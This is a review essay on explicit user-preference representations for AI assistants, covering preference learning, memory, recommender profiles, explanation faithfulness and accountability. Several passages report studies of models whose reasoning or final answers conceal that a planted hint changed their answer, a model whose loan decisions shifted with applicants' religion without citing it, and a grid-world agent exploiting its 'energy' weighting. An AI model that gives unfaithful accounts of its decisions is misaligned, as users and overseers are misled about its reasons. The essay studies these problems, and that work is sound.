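*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version of this cycle. A writing assistant summarised documents or wrote emails from notes for 200 rounds, and GPT-4 simulated a user who edited the results. The user had hidden preferences that depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful stories for news articles. After each substantial edit, the method, CIPHER, had a language model describe the preference behind it.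 The best versions combined the descriptions from the five most similar earlier documents to guide the next text.

When the system did no learning, the user had to change about 48,300 tokens in the summaries and 31,100 in the emails. With CIPHER, the totals fell to 33,000 and 8,400. With a system given the hidden preferences, they were only 6,600 and 1,900, so the descriptions CIPHER learned were still far from perfect. In the summary task, about half of them were closer to the preference for another kind of document than to the preference they were supposed to describe.

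Writing the preference down did help, though. When the researchers showed the model five past edits without describing them, the user changed about 38,600 tokens in the summaries, and the emails needed about as much editing as with no learning. Tying each description to its context mattered even more. Using one description of the user for all documents led to more editing of summaries than no learning. The evidence from real people is limited. Three people edited 20 texts to fit preferences the researchers gave them, so the study does not show how well the method learns someone's own wishes.

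*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) replaces the growing collection of descriptions with a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." Its method, CLIPR, looks for ways the available options differ and asks the user about those the conversation has not settled. It then writes the rules, acts on them and receives feedback on its decisions. When accuracy drops well below its past average, CLIPR can ask the user again and propose new rules. It adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged.

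The table compares CLIPR with CIPHER and GATE, a method that asks questions before acting and keeps the raw transcript of the answers. The figures are percentages of choices that matched the user's preferences.

| Test | No information about the user | GATE | CIPHER | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests | 50.3 | 64.0 | 72.8 | 83.3 |
| Tidying a house | 28.0 | 33.8 | 44.4 | 47.8 |
| Fetching objects | 30.8 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 67.1 |
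| Study with 30 people, familiar cases | not tested | 69.5 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| Study with 30 people, unfamiliar cases | not tested | 85.3 | 80.5 | 87.3 |

CLIPR's lead over GATE suggests that rules work better than a transcript, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing rules, because CLIPR also learned from feedback on its decisions, while GATE only asked questions in advance. The first three tests also used invented preference profiles.

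The unfamiliar cases in the human study involved new objects or constraints, or were set outside the kitchen, but depended on the same preferences. CLIPR was only two points ahead of GATE on these cases, and Hyk and Saisubramanian report a significant advantage only over CIPHER. All three methods did better on the unfamiliar cases than on the familiar ones, so this was not a demanding test of whether rules carry over to new situations.

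There is better evidence that rules carry over to other models. When four language models used one another's rules, many of the rules still worked well, and some worked better than the model's own, though the results varied with the task and the pair of models. So a company could replace the language model behind a booking assistant and keep each traveller's profile, which it could not do with a user embedding because the numbers work only in the system that learned them.

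The check on revisions also gave some protection against bad information. When a simulated user deliberately gave false answers, CLIPR adopted 8 of the 33 revisions it proposed.

### Asking before acting

Corrections come only after a mistake, but an assistant that asks good questions in advance can prevent one. Montazeralghaem and colleagues use finished profiles to train a model to ask such questions. A language model sorts the entries in a film viewer's profile from general, such as favourite genres, to specific, such as favourite directors, and writes questions that would reveal them. The researchers then delete the entries, most specific first, until the profile is empty. At each step, they pair what is left with the question that would restore the deleted entry. A second model trained on these pairs learns to rebuild a profile from nothing, starting with broad questions.

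The model recovered the profiles better after training, but another language model simulated the user and answered from the profile that the questions were meant to recover. Real people may not have a ready answer, and their answers can depend on how the assistant asks.

Most decisions also don't require recovering a user's whole profile. CLIPR comes closer to asking only what a decision requires, because its questions are about differences between the options that are expected to come up. Unlike minimax regret, neither method calculates how much an answer could improve the decision, so neither can determine when another question is no longer worth asking.

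### Do models follow what they read?

A profile helps only if the model uses it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with conversations in which a user mentions a preference, talks about other things, and then makes a request for which a generic answer would probably violate it. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most of the models followed the preference less than 10 per cent of the time. On restaurant requests, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7 to 91 per cent, so the model could evidently use the preference but usually did not without the reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped that model.

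Those models are now well out of date, but some of their successors still had trouble with preferences mentioned much earlier in a conversation. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on conversations with 100 invented users. Scores fell as the conversations grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and they fell further when more of the unrelated talk came after the preference. Models also did worse when users hinted at a preference instead of stating it, or when the models had to extend a preference to a new area, for example from cruelty-free cosmetics to cleaning products.

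A written profile should solve the problem of distance by putting the preference next to the request, provided the right sentence reaches the model. *Leto* (2026) describes a memory system that supplied the right sentence in 84 per cent of cases on Zhao and colleagues' test, compared with 12 to 69 per cent for other memory systems. Even when the model received the preference, it followed it only 64 per cent of the time with Leto and 32 to 56 per cent with the others.

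Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, examined preferences about how an assistant should help, such as when it should ask before acting. Four simulated users each worked with an assistant for 99 sessions representing four months. Each user had 14 such preferences, some differing between work and private life, and changed five settings during that time. The users reacted to what the assistant did without naming the settings they wanted. The researchers compared a text file, which a language model keeps up to date and the assistant reads in full, with three memory systems that search past material. The table shows average percentages for four language models.

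| What the assistant got right | No memory | Search-based memory | Text file | Told the right setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setting the user wanted | 49.6 | 49.9–50.0 | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| Both settings, where work and private life differ | 21.8 | 19.9–22.2 | 14.4 | 99.5 |
| The setting before and after a change | 11.2 | 10.8–15.0 | 25.4 | 98.3 |

Choosing at random would have given 45.2 per cent in the first row, so the search-based systems hardly helped. They brought a relevant preference to the model's attention in only 7 of 334 sampled cases, while the text file did so in 60 of 111. For instance, after one user had objected to an unprompted reminder, the simplest of the three systems retrieved the reminder but not the objection.

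The text file caused a different problem. The assistant applied rules from private life at work and rules from work in private life. The second row covers only 18 pairs of settings, so the drop from 21.8 to 14.4 per cent may be partly chance. But Gao and colleagues also found that a preference could do harm outside the context it came from.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models apply a stored preference only when they should. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide one answer but not the other. In one pair, the user accepts only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to buy at a market stall. When the user had enough credit for a hand-poured coffee, Claude Opus 5 correctly recommended one. When the credit covered only coffee from the self-service urn, it wrongly applied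 the preference and told the user to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

The eight models used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of the pairs, but gave a suitable answer to both in only 4 to 18 per cent. When they could choose from four prepared replies, they got 24 to 66 per cent of pairs right, so they could often recognise a suitable answer that they would not have written. A stricter instruction raised one model's score for written answers, that of GPT-6 Astra, from 17.9 to 26.8 per cent.

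These scores depend on another language model's judgement. They also leave out answers that covered both possibilities, such as one suggestion for eating alone and another for company, which some users would find helpful. Still, the older models in the 2025 results forgot preferences, while these apply them where they don't belong. In the main test, Lu and colleagues gave the model the preference in a list, but models chose a prepared reply that misapplied it about as often when it appeared in earlier turns of the conversation instead. A booking assistant that made the same mistake would use a traveller's preference for the cheapest train when booking for the traveller's elderly mother, even if she had to change trains twice.

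### Recommender profiles that users can edit

*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes that recommender systems replace the user embedding with a text summary short enough for the user to check and edit, and base their recommendations only on that summary. A user could then correct a wrong inference, or say what they would like to watch in future rather than what they have watched.

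In one illustration, a system infers from nine film ratings that a user dislikes romantic comedies and complicated films. The user deletes the remark about complicated films from the system's written summary and explains that refined romantic comedies are fine, but films about drunken behaviour are not. The system then stops recommending *The Waterboy* and recommends *Roman Holiday* instead. A longer summary records more of a person's taste but takes more effort to check.

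Radlinski and colleagues hoped that this would reduce accuracy only slightly, and later results are encouraging. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier studies found written profiles about as accurate as existing systems. According to *SciNUP* (2025), written profiles can compete with a form of collaborative filtering, particularly for new users. However, the profiles can omit dislikes. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) derived its profiles from reviews that averaged 4 out of 5, so the vast majority listed only things the user liked. Developers are now adapting the idea to large commercial systems. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a lasting profile that several recommendation systems share and that users can see and refine in their own words.

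Zhou and colleagues tested whether editing a profile changes recommendations. They took film viewers' profiles, added a sentence asking for more or less of some topic, and compared the rankings before and after. The 94 topics included genres, such as mystery, and content warnings, such as "the dog dies". They measured the chance that a film on the topic ranks above a film not on it.

| How the system ranked the films | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
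|---|---|---|
| Similarity between embeddings of the profile and the film | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |
| A language model's score for each film | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| The same, with the topic marked in each film's description | +13.0 points | −16.8 points |

With the embedding method, asking for less of a topic produced more of it, probably because any mention of the topic made the profile more similar to films about it. The language model moved the rankings in the right direction, but only slightly. The effect grew several times larger once the descriptions included which films the topic applied to, so much of the weakness came from the model lacking that information. All of these tests used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably have more information about the films.

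### Testing whether the profile causes the choice

A written profile easily passes three of the four tests of explicitness, since it is distinct, readable and editable. However, a sentence added to it may contradict an older one. Zhou and colleagues got larger effects when a language model rewrote the whole profile than when they added a sentence at the end, and they suspect that the rewriting removed such contradictions.

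Reading a profile cannot show whether it causes the system's choices. *SciNUP* mentions a study of music listeners in which how well a profile seemed to represent someone was only weakly related to how well the recommendations worked. To find out, the designer has to change the profile and observe the result. Lu and colleagues did this by removing the stored preferences. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-6 Astra's use of the preference fell from 78 to 11 in situations where it was appropriate, and from 67 to 11 where it was not. The profile clearly affected the answers, but its effect was nearly as large in situations where the preference should not have been used.

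The same test works for the booking assistant. Suppose the profile says "prefers direct trains", and the assistant books a direct train for 40 out of 50 past timetables. When the designer deletes the sentence, the assistant still books 37 direct trains, and when the designer replaces it with "prefers trains with a change", it books 35. The sentence has almost no effect, and the direct bookings come mainly from the language model's existing tendencies, although a traveller who saw only the first result would conclude that the assistant follows the profile. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the designer should repeat each booking several times. The designer should also include trips for which the sentence ought not to matter, such as a ticket for someone else.

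### Agents that buy and negotiate

This test matters most when the assistant spends money. The coffee example shows how a model can follow a remembered taste and violate a limit that the situation imposes. Li and colleagues also found that assistants chose the right setting less often for preferences about actions, such as whether to ask first, than for preferences about the style of a reply. On some settings for gathering information, the assistants mostly asked too few questions and acted on assumptions about missing facts, even after learning the right setting.

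The same researchers note that current agent software cannot enforce many such preferences, for example by holding back an action until the user approves it. They therefore built a separate program that carries out whichever setting the assistant selects. A designer could handle purchases the same way. The traveller could read "Ask me before spending more than 100 euros" in the profile, while the payment program enforces the limit regardless of the language model's output.

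Negotiation is harder to secure this way. A traveller might tell an agent to try for a hotel room at 70 euros and accept up to 90. A payment limit would stop the agent from paying 95, but not from telling the hotel that 90 is acceptable. None of these benchmarks tests bargaining with a seller, so they offer only indirect evidence of how an agent would behave. An agent that uses a stored preference whenever the subject comes up seems likely to reveal it to the wrong party.

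### Vague sentences and default habits

If a traveller writes "I don't mind a slower train if it saves real money", a language model must first interpret whether 30 euros counts as real money before it can choose between trains A and B. The traveller may never notice this step. Stronger wording has some effect. When Zhou and colleagues worded a request for more of a topic more forcefully, the change in the rankings rose from 4.7 to 5.7 points. But nobody could have predicted the size of that increase from the words, whereas anyone can calculate the effect of raising the value of an hour from 20 to 40 euros.

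Written profiles can contain numbers, however. "Take the slower train if it saves more than 20 euros for each extra hour" is as exact as the total-cost formula, and ordinary code can do the calculation. The profile can also include exceptions that a formula expresses badly, such as "not for client meetings, and not when I'm travelling with the children". In the transplant study, language models predicted people's choices better when they received the fitted weights along with the written explanations.

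When the profile doesn't cover a case, the model falls back on its defaults, and sometimes it does so even when the profile is clear. In cases where users' wishes changed or differed between contexts, Li and colleagues found that most of the wrong settings matched what the same model chose with no memory. Choosing the right setting did not always change the behaviour either. One assistant chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section with three reasons for its answer. For five settings, including brief answers and hidden reasoning, telling the model what the user wanted raised correct selections from 33 to 96 per cent, but the share of replies that complied rose only from 24 to 59 per cent.

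Gârbacea argues that instructions in a prompt can guide a model's surface behaviour but do not easily change how it reasons, and suggests training the model on a user's stable, long-term preferences and using the prompt for the immediate context. This might remove defaults that persist despite instructions, but the traveller could no longer correct the trained preferences by editing a sentence.

Finding the assistant's defaults first takes less work. The designer can run the assistant with an empty profile on a range of timetables and show the traveller the bookings it would make. The traveller then needs to write sentences only where these bookings are wrong. For example, if the assistant books B without any profile and the traveller would rather keep the 30 euros, it is worth adding a sentence that says so.

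## Explaining a decision by the preferences behind it

Suppose the assistant books train A, and the traveller, who could have arrived an hour earlier on train B, asks for an explanation. They may want to know why the assistant chose A, why it did not choose B, or what would have changed the result. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that every explanation compares possibilities, so "why A?" always means "why A instead of something else?" In practice, the three questions still require different information.

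At 20 euros an hour, the total-cost formula answers all of them:

- *Why A?* Its total cost is 120 euros, the lowest on sale.
- *Why not B?* B saves an hour, which is worth 20 euros to the traveller, but costs 30 euros more.
- *What would have changed the result?* The assistant would have booked B if an hour were worth more than 30 euros. It would also have done so if B had cost less than 80 euros, or if A had cost more than 70 or taken longer than three and a half hours.

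The fares and durations are facts about the trains, but the value of an hour is a claim about the traveller. A traveller who would pay 35 euros to save an hour can see from the figure of 30 that the assistant has underestimated the value of their time, and can correct the stored number. A traveller who would pay only 10 has a good reason to keep the ticket.

### Chains of simple comparisons

Many people don't think of their time as having a price, and a sum with ten terms is hard to check. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) justifies recommendations without showing any utilities. Suppose the traveller once told the assistant they would rather travel for three hours at 60 euros than for two hours at 85. Train B takes two hours and costs 90 euros, so it is worse than the train they turned down. The assistant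 can therefore explain why A beats B without putting a value on an hour.

The method recommends an option only if every additive utility function that fits the person's earlier statements ranks it at least as high as the alternative. In the paper's example, someone chooses between two offices.

| Office | Commute | Gym | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45 minutes | No | 450 m² | 5,000 euros |
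| Y | 15 minutes | Yes | 180 m² | 12,500 euros |

The renter has already compared three pairs of other offices, and the answers imply that X is better. To show this, the system introduces an imaginary office with a 15-minute commute, no gym, 450 m² and a cost of 12,500 euros:

1. X beats the imaginary office, because the lower cost outweighs the longer commute.
2. The imaginary office beats Y, because the extra space outweighs the gym.

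Each step involves only two attributes, which Belahcene and colleagues expect people to find easier than comparing all four at once. An algorithm builds the chain by pairing each drawback of the recommended option with a stronger advantage. Such a chain always exists if the person's statements refer to only two levels of each attribute and each statement compares options that differ in two attributes. It never needs more steps than half the number of attributes plus two. If the statements can refer to more than two levels, the shortest chain can be arbitrarily long, even with three attributes.

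Some recommendations have no such chain. The renter's answers also imply that a short commute, a gym and more space *together* justify the higher cost, but none of them does alone. The algorithm then has no single advantage to pair with the cost, so the system has to fall back on a more complicated comparison.

The chain for X is also weaker than it looks, because the renter stated neither step. The first follows from two of their answers by transitivity. The second requires subtracting one answer from another, which is valid only if the renter's preferences are additive. A renter who wants a gym only when the commute is short could give all three answers and still reject the second step. The 2015 paper leaves tests with real decision makers to later work.

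Earlier decisions can be used to explain a new one, just as earlier comparisons can. Ouerdane, in *The challenges of "intelligent" decision support*, describes a committee of five jurors who rank candidates, and each juror approves everyone above some point in their own ranking. Whenever the committee accepts one candidate and rejects another, at least one juror must have approved the first but not the second. A new candidate complains about being rejected. If the committee had accepted this person, only juror 5 could have approved them but not the rejected candidate *d*, and only juror 4 could have approved them but not the rejected candidate *f*. Both jurors rank another rejected candidate, *e*, above the newcomer, so both would have had to approve *e* as well. But the committee accepted *c* and rejected *e*, and only jurors 4 and 5 prefer *c* to *e*. If both had approved *e*, no juror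 could have approved *c* but not *e*, so accepting the newcomer would contradict the committee's past decisions.

These arguments prove that a result follows from what people have already accepted, but they do not show how the system reached it. Rosenfeld and Richardson call an argument for accepting a decision a *justification*, which need not have any connection to how the system decided. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that its logic matches the system's own. An assistant could pick A by tossing a coin and then give the argument about the 85-euro train. The traveller would have a sound reason to keep the ticket but could not use that argument to predict what the assistant will book next week.

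### Explaining a policy that stores no preferences

Suppose the network trained on 300 past bookings chose train A. To see what would have changed this choice, a designer can raise A's fare until the network books B, as with a reward model. The traveller then learns as much about the effect of the fare as they would have from the formula. The designer can't test in this way what the network would book if the traveller valued an hour at 40 euros, because the network has no such number to change.

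*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) partly answers the question "why not B?" by comparing the expected outcomes of a learned policy with those of an alternative policy. For the trains, this would show that B arrives an hour earlier and costs 30 euros more. Without a preference, however, the comparison doesn't explain why saving 30 euros mattered more than arriving an hour earlier.

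To answer "why A?", designers often use *feature attributions*, which score each part of the input by its influence on the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two checks of these scores. Removing the highest-scoring parts should change the model's prediction, and keeping only those parts should preserve it. An attribution that passes both checks might establish that price influenced the booking more than duration did, but it would not show the rate at which the network trades one for the other.

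A designer can estimate that rate by fitting a formula to the policy's choices, and some language models can partly report it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 invented people. Each person chose between products of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators, according to randomly assigned weights on five attributes. The training data did not include the weights. The researchers used regression to estimate the weights behind each model's new choices, then asked the model to report those weights.

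| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training used correct reports for half of the invented people, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. So a model's reports of the preferences behind its learned behaviour can be fairly accurate, although a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44 per cent of the variation in the weights unexplained. They are also only reports, so a traveller who corrected one would not change the next booking.

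### What stated reasons leave out

Assistants that use language models usually explain their decisions in free text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that such explanations are often plausible but may have no relation to the computation behind the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a practical test, which is to change one detail and see whether the decision and the explanation change together. For example, if inserting the word "secretly" changes a model's judgement of someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

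*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this idea to 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The 498 multiple-choice questions came with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with a range from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models. The rate was 35.5 per cent when the hint was a statement that the model had given that answer before.

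Users often see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent of reasoning texts and zero per cent of final answers.

The rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same texts raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9 to 97.3. An earlier test by Yanda Chen and others gave DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 39 per cent, compared with 74.8 in Young's test, which used more explicit hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the measure, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and can mention it in a final check without having relied on it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking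 for an explanation may change the decision, and that both the decision and the explanation can vary between identical runs, so a single run is weak evidence.

Some tests use realistic decisions instead of planted hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about job applications, loans and university admissions. An automated procedure proposed factors that might matter, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and compared the decisions. It flagged a factor if changing that factor shifted the decisions significantly and the models cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

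Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the loan applications mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Each explanation reads well on its own, and the omission is visible only when the two are compared. However, the effects were small, and in many other cases the models cited the factor that mattered.

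Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested models' answers to "why not another?" Small open models chose among short profiles, then named a fact they said was missing from a profile they had rejected. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact. For the others, Rastogi added either the missing fact or an unrelated sentence of similar length to the rejected profile and asked again. With three models and four options, when only one of the two additions moved the choice to the rejected profile, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the unrelated sentence. This result did not replicate with three other models, or with the original three models and six options. A more robust finding was that the same unrelated sentence attracted more choices when added to the profile the model had criticised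 than to one it had not mentioned. Part of the effect therefore did not depend on the content of the complaint.

An assistant with a formula can also give a misleading explanation if a language model writes it without access to the calculation. It is safer to calculate the differences in price and time and the 30-euro switching point, and use the language model only to phrase them.

### Do preference-based explanations help people?

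A faithful explanation may still not help its reader. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) tested whether explanations help people notice when a system's preferences differ from theirs. A delivery robot planned routes that traded travel time against collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each objective, the system looked for another efficient route that was noticeably better on that objective, then explained what that route would make worse. For example, the robot might reject a route that was five minutes shorter because it would raise expected collisions by 0.4.

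The researchers gave each of 99 participants a set of preferences as prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and asked whether the robot's route was the best available. Everyone saw the route's time, collisions and intrusiveness, and about half also saw the explanations. The fitted statistical model implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
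|---|---|---|
| The robot's route was best for the participant | 68% | 89% |
| Another route was better | 44% | 75% |

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 and raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A score that rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised it in wrong ones also rose, so the added confidence was mostly well placed. Worryingly, people were just as confident when the robot's preferences differed from theirs, although they were right less often. Without an explanation, they did slightly worse than chance in those cases.

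The explanations never stated the robot's weights, so the benefit may have come from seeing the alternatives. A booking site already shows alternatives when it lists both A and B, whatever software ranks them. The researchers also gave the participants preferences in dollars, which are easier to apply to a route than preferences they had never put into numbers.

*Human-centred explanations for artificial intelligence systems* (2024) compares preferences more directly, with an interface that lets users enter their own and see them beside those of a recommender system. After a user trial, the researchers concluded that users could appreciate how their preferences influence recommendations and how the computer's preferences might differ from their own. Such a display could address the problem that Sukkerd and colleagues found, but showing that users appreciate a difference is weaker evidence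 than showing that they make better decisions because of it.

People's liking for an explanation is even weaker evidence that it helps them. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* reports a study of learned policies in which 82 participants saw pairs of explanations and picked the one that helped them more to understand the agent. These choices can guide interface design, but someone may favour an explanation that leaves them no better at spotting a bad booking.

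### When a readable preference does not explain the choice

An explicit preference explains a choice only to the extent that it caused that choice. *User-Centric Preference-Based Decision Making* (Nunes, Miles and colleagues, 2012) presents a program that chooses an option from preferences stated in a rich, readable language. Those preferences were meant to justify both the choice and the rejection of the other options. But the program also favours options that are less extreme or offer good trade-offs compared with the others, because people tend to do so. Users don't state these tendencies as preferences, so if one of them determines the choice in a close case, an explanation that cites only the user's statements is incomplete. The gap is bigger for the heart-transplant policy, because its network does not use the public's six weights to rank patients. The weights can therefore justify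 the policy without explaining a particular ranking.

The attributes also have to mean something to the person reading the explanation. Sukkerd and colleagues point out that a total intrusiveness score is unintelligible, so their system instead reports, for example, that the robot will be "somewhat intrusive" at two locations. A booking assistant that explains a choice by a "comfort score" of 7.3 has the same problem.

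A preference can pass both of these tests and still leave open why the system has it. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, trained an agent to survive in a grid world. At every step, one neural network sets weights for achievement, energy and safety. Another estimates how much each action will contribute to these goals, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum. Anyone can read the weights, and they help determine the action. But the network that sets them learned only from how long the agent survived, and nobody can read why it sets them as it does. Liu and colleagues warn that "an interpretable output variable does not necessarily imply an interpretable causal mechanism".

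In their experiments, for example, the agent sometimes put nearly all the weight on energy when no batteries were left to collect. The behaviour trained for that weighting normally ends the episode by seeking help once the batteries are gone, so it had little training in some low-energy states. Its actions in those states happened to keep the agent alive longer, and the first network learned to exploit this. The label "energy" no longer described what the agent was doing, so an observer would wrongly assume that it was looking for energy.

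A booking assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose that before each trip, a network trained to minimise cancellations sets the value of an hour of the traveller's time. For one trip it sets the value at 45 euros, and the assistant books B. The explanation "B, because an hour is worth 45 euros to you today" correctly describes the calculation, but the traveller will want to know where the 45 came from. The designer can find out by changing one detail of the trip at a time. If the figure drops to 20 when B's ticket becomes refundable, the 45 euros didn't measure the value of the traveller's time. Training had led the network to set a higher figure when that favoured a non-refundable ticket, because people rarely cancel those.

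## Answering for decisions made on someone's behalf

A traveller who dislikes a booking can cancel it and correct the assistant. Other people have less control over the software that decides for them. A company's software may choose trains for a thousand employees, a charity's may decide which food pantry gets a delivery, and a hospital's may one day advise on treating an unconscious patient. According to the accountability argument, such systems need an explicit preference representation even if learned behaviour would choose just as well:

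1. Whoever decides for other people must be able to justify the decision and correct it.
2. To justify a decision, one has to name the trade-offs behind it.
3. Only an explicit representation fixes those trade-offs in advance.

If all three premises are true, learned behaviour alone is not enough for any system that decides for others.

### Do all decisions need reasons?

Justifying a decision and correcting it are separate duties. A railway that refunds every wrongly booked ticket corrects its mistakes without explaining them, and for a train ticket that is usually enough. A hospital may explain very well why it withdrew treatment but be unable to reverse the decision. When a mistake is harder to undo, the justification matters more and has to come earlier.

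Some decisions are legitimate even though nobody names a trade-off. English juries give no reasons for their verdicts, and a school that allocates places by lottery can justify the result by the fairness of the draw. If one train is cheaper, faster and more comfortable than another, choosing it involves no trade-off. The premise is more plausible when a decision-maker gives up some of one good for another and somebody is worse off as a result. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) argue in *WeBuildAI* that optimisation cannot find the right balance between efficiency and fairness, so people have to choose it. They add that even people who share principles tend to disagree about which objectives, thresholds and trade-offs to write into an algorithm.

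Like an explicit representation, a trained network fixes trade-offs in advance if nobody retrains it, because it will treat the same case the same way next month. A company could publish the network's bookings for 200 standard trips and promise not to change them, but employees would have to work out from those bookings how the network weighs time against money. If the company instead publishes the value it places on time, 20 euros an hour, employees can dispute that figure before the software books any tickets.

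### Detecting discrimination

Discrimination is a good test of the argument because the people who suffer it often can't detect it from their own case. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. Human decisions are so ambiguous that courts struggle to establish whether anyone discriminated. With appropriate legal requirements, investigators can examine an algorithm's whole decision process. Designers also have to be more specific than human decision-makers, which makes trade-offs between competing values visible.

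Much of this comparison between algorithms and people also holds for learned behaviour. Investigators can give a trained network two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and they can inspect the training data and the objective the developers chose. But a stated preference makes some kinds of discrimination easier to find. If a company's booking software values an hour of a manager's time at 40 euros and a cleaner's at 15, anyone who reads the settings can see the difference. With a network, an auditor would have to test many pairs of trips to find it.

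Equal weights can still produce unequal results. If the software values everyone's time at 20 euros an hour but ignores changes of train, employees who use wheelchairs get much worse journeys than their colleagues, even though the weights are the same. This problem is obvious from the journeys but can't be found by reading the weights.

Critics of the accountability argument can argue that society should judge organisations by their results. Auditors would compare the bookings different groups receive, the company would pay for harm its software causes, and any employee could appeal to a person with the power to rebook. None of these measures requires the software to contain preferences that people can read.

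Appeals and liability work best for large, visible mistakes. An employee who loses ten minutes on every trip is unlikely to appeal and would find it hard to prove any harm. Audits can detect small, systematic losses, but auditors need to know who belongs to which group, and that information is often sensitive. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, allows developers, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

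A further objection is that published weights can give a contested choice false authority. In the heart-transplant study, the policy used average weights although the respondents disagreed widely. People who see only the average may check the arithmetic without asking whose views went into it. The organisation can reduce this risk by publishing the spread of opinions and the names of the groups it consulted. Publishing the weights still lets critics challenge them, whereas a network's trade-offs may be just as open to dispute without anyone knowing what they are.

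### Learned weights and written rules at a food charity

Lee and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining explicit preferences at 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors offer it surplus food, its dispatchers choose a recipient organisation such as a food pantry, and volunteers drive the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. They often chose convenient recipients, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to places in greater need could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

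The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed on factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program then fitted a linear model with a weight for each factor. The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but Lee and colleagues report that the linear model was both the most accurate and the easiest to explain.

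Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, for example by assigning points to different levels of poverty. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. Finally, the 15 saw graphs of both models, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and reviewed the cases where the models' answers differed from each other or from the participant's own. Ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their written rules.

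| Result | Learned weights | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who chose this model | 10 | 5 |
| Average accuracy on 50 new comparisons (14 participants) | 83% | 78% |
| Participants for whom this model was more accurate (one tie) | 10 | 3 |

Many of the ten who chose the learned model did so because they had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others thought it weighed the factors with more nuance, or preferred its smooth scores to the sudden steps in their own rules. Four of the five who kept their written rules thought the rules gave the right weight to what mattered and ignored what did not. The learned models had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as giving ever more weight to larger organisations.

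The fifth, a manager at a recipient organisation, had a different reason. His learned model predicted 90 per cent of his new answers and his written rules only 76 per cent, but he did not trust the answers themselves. He believed that a policy should follow from principles rather than from a series of individual cases, so he saw no reason to give up the rules when they did not match his choices.

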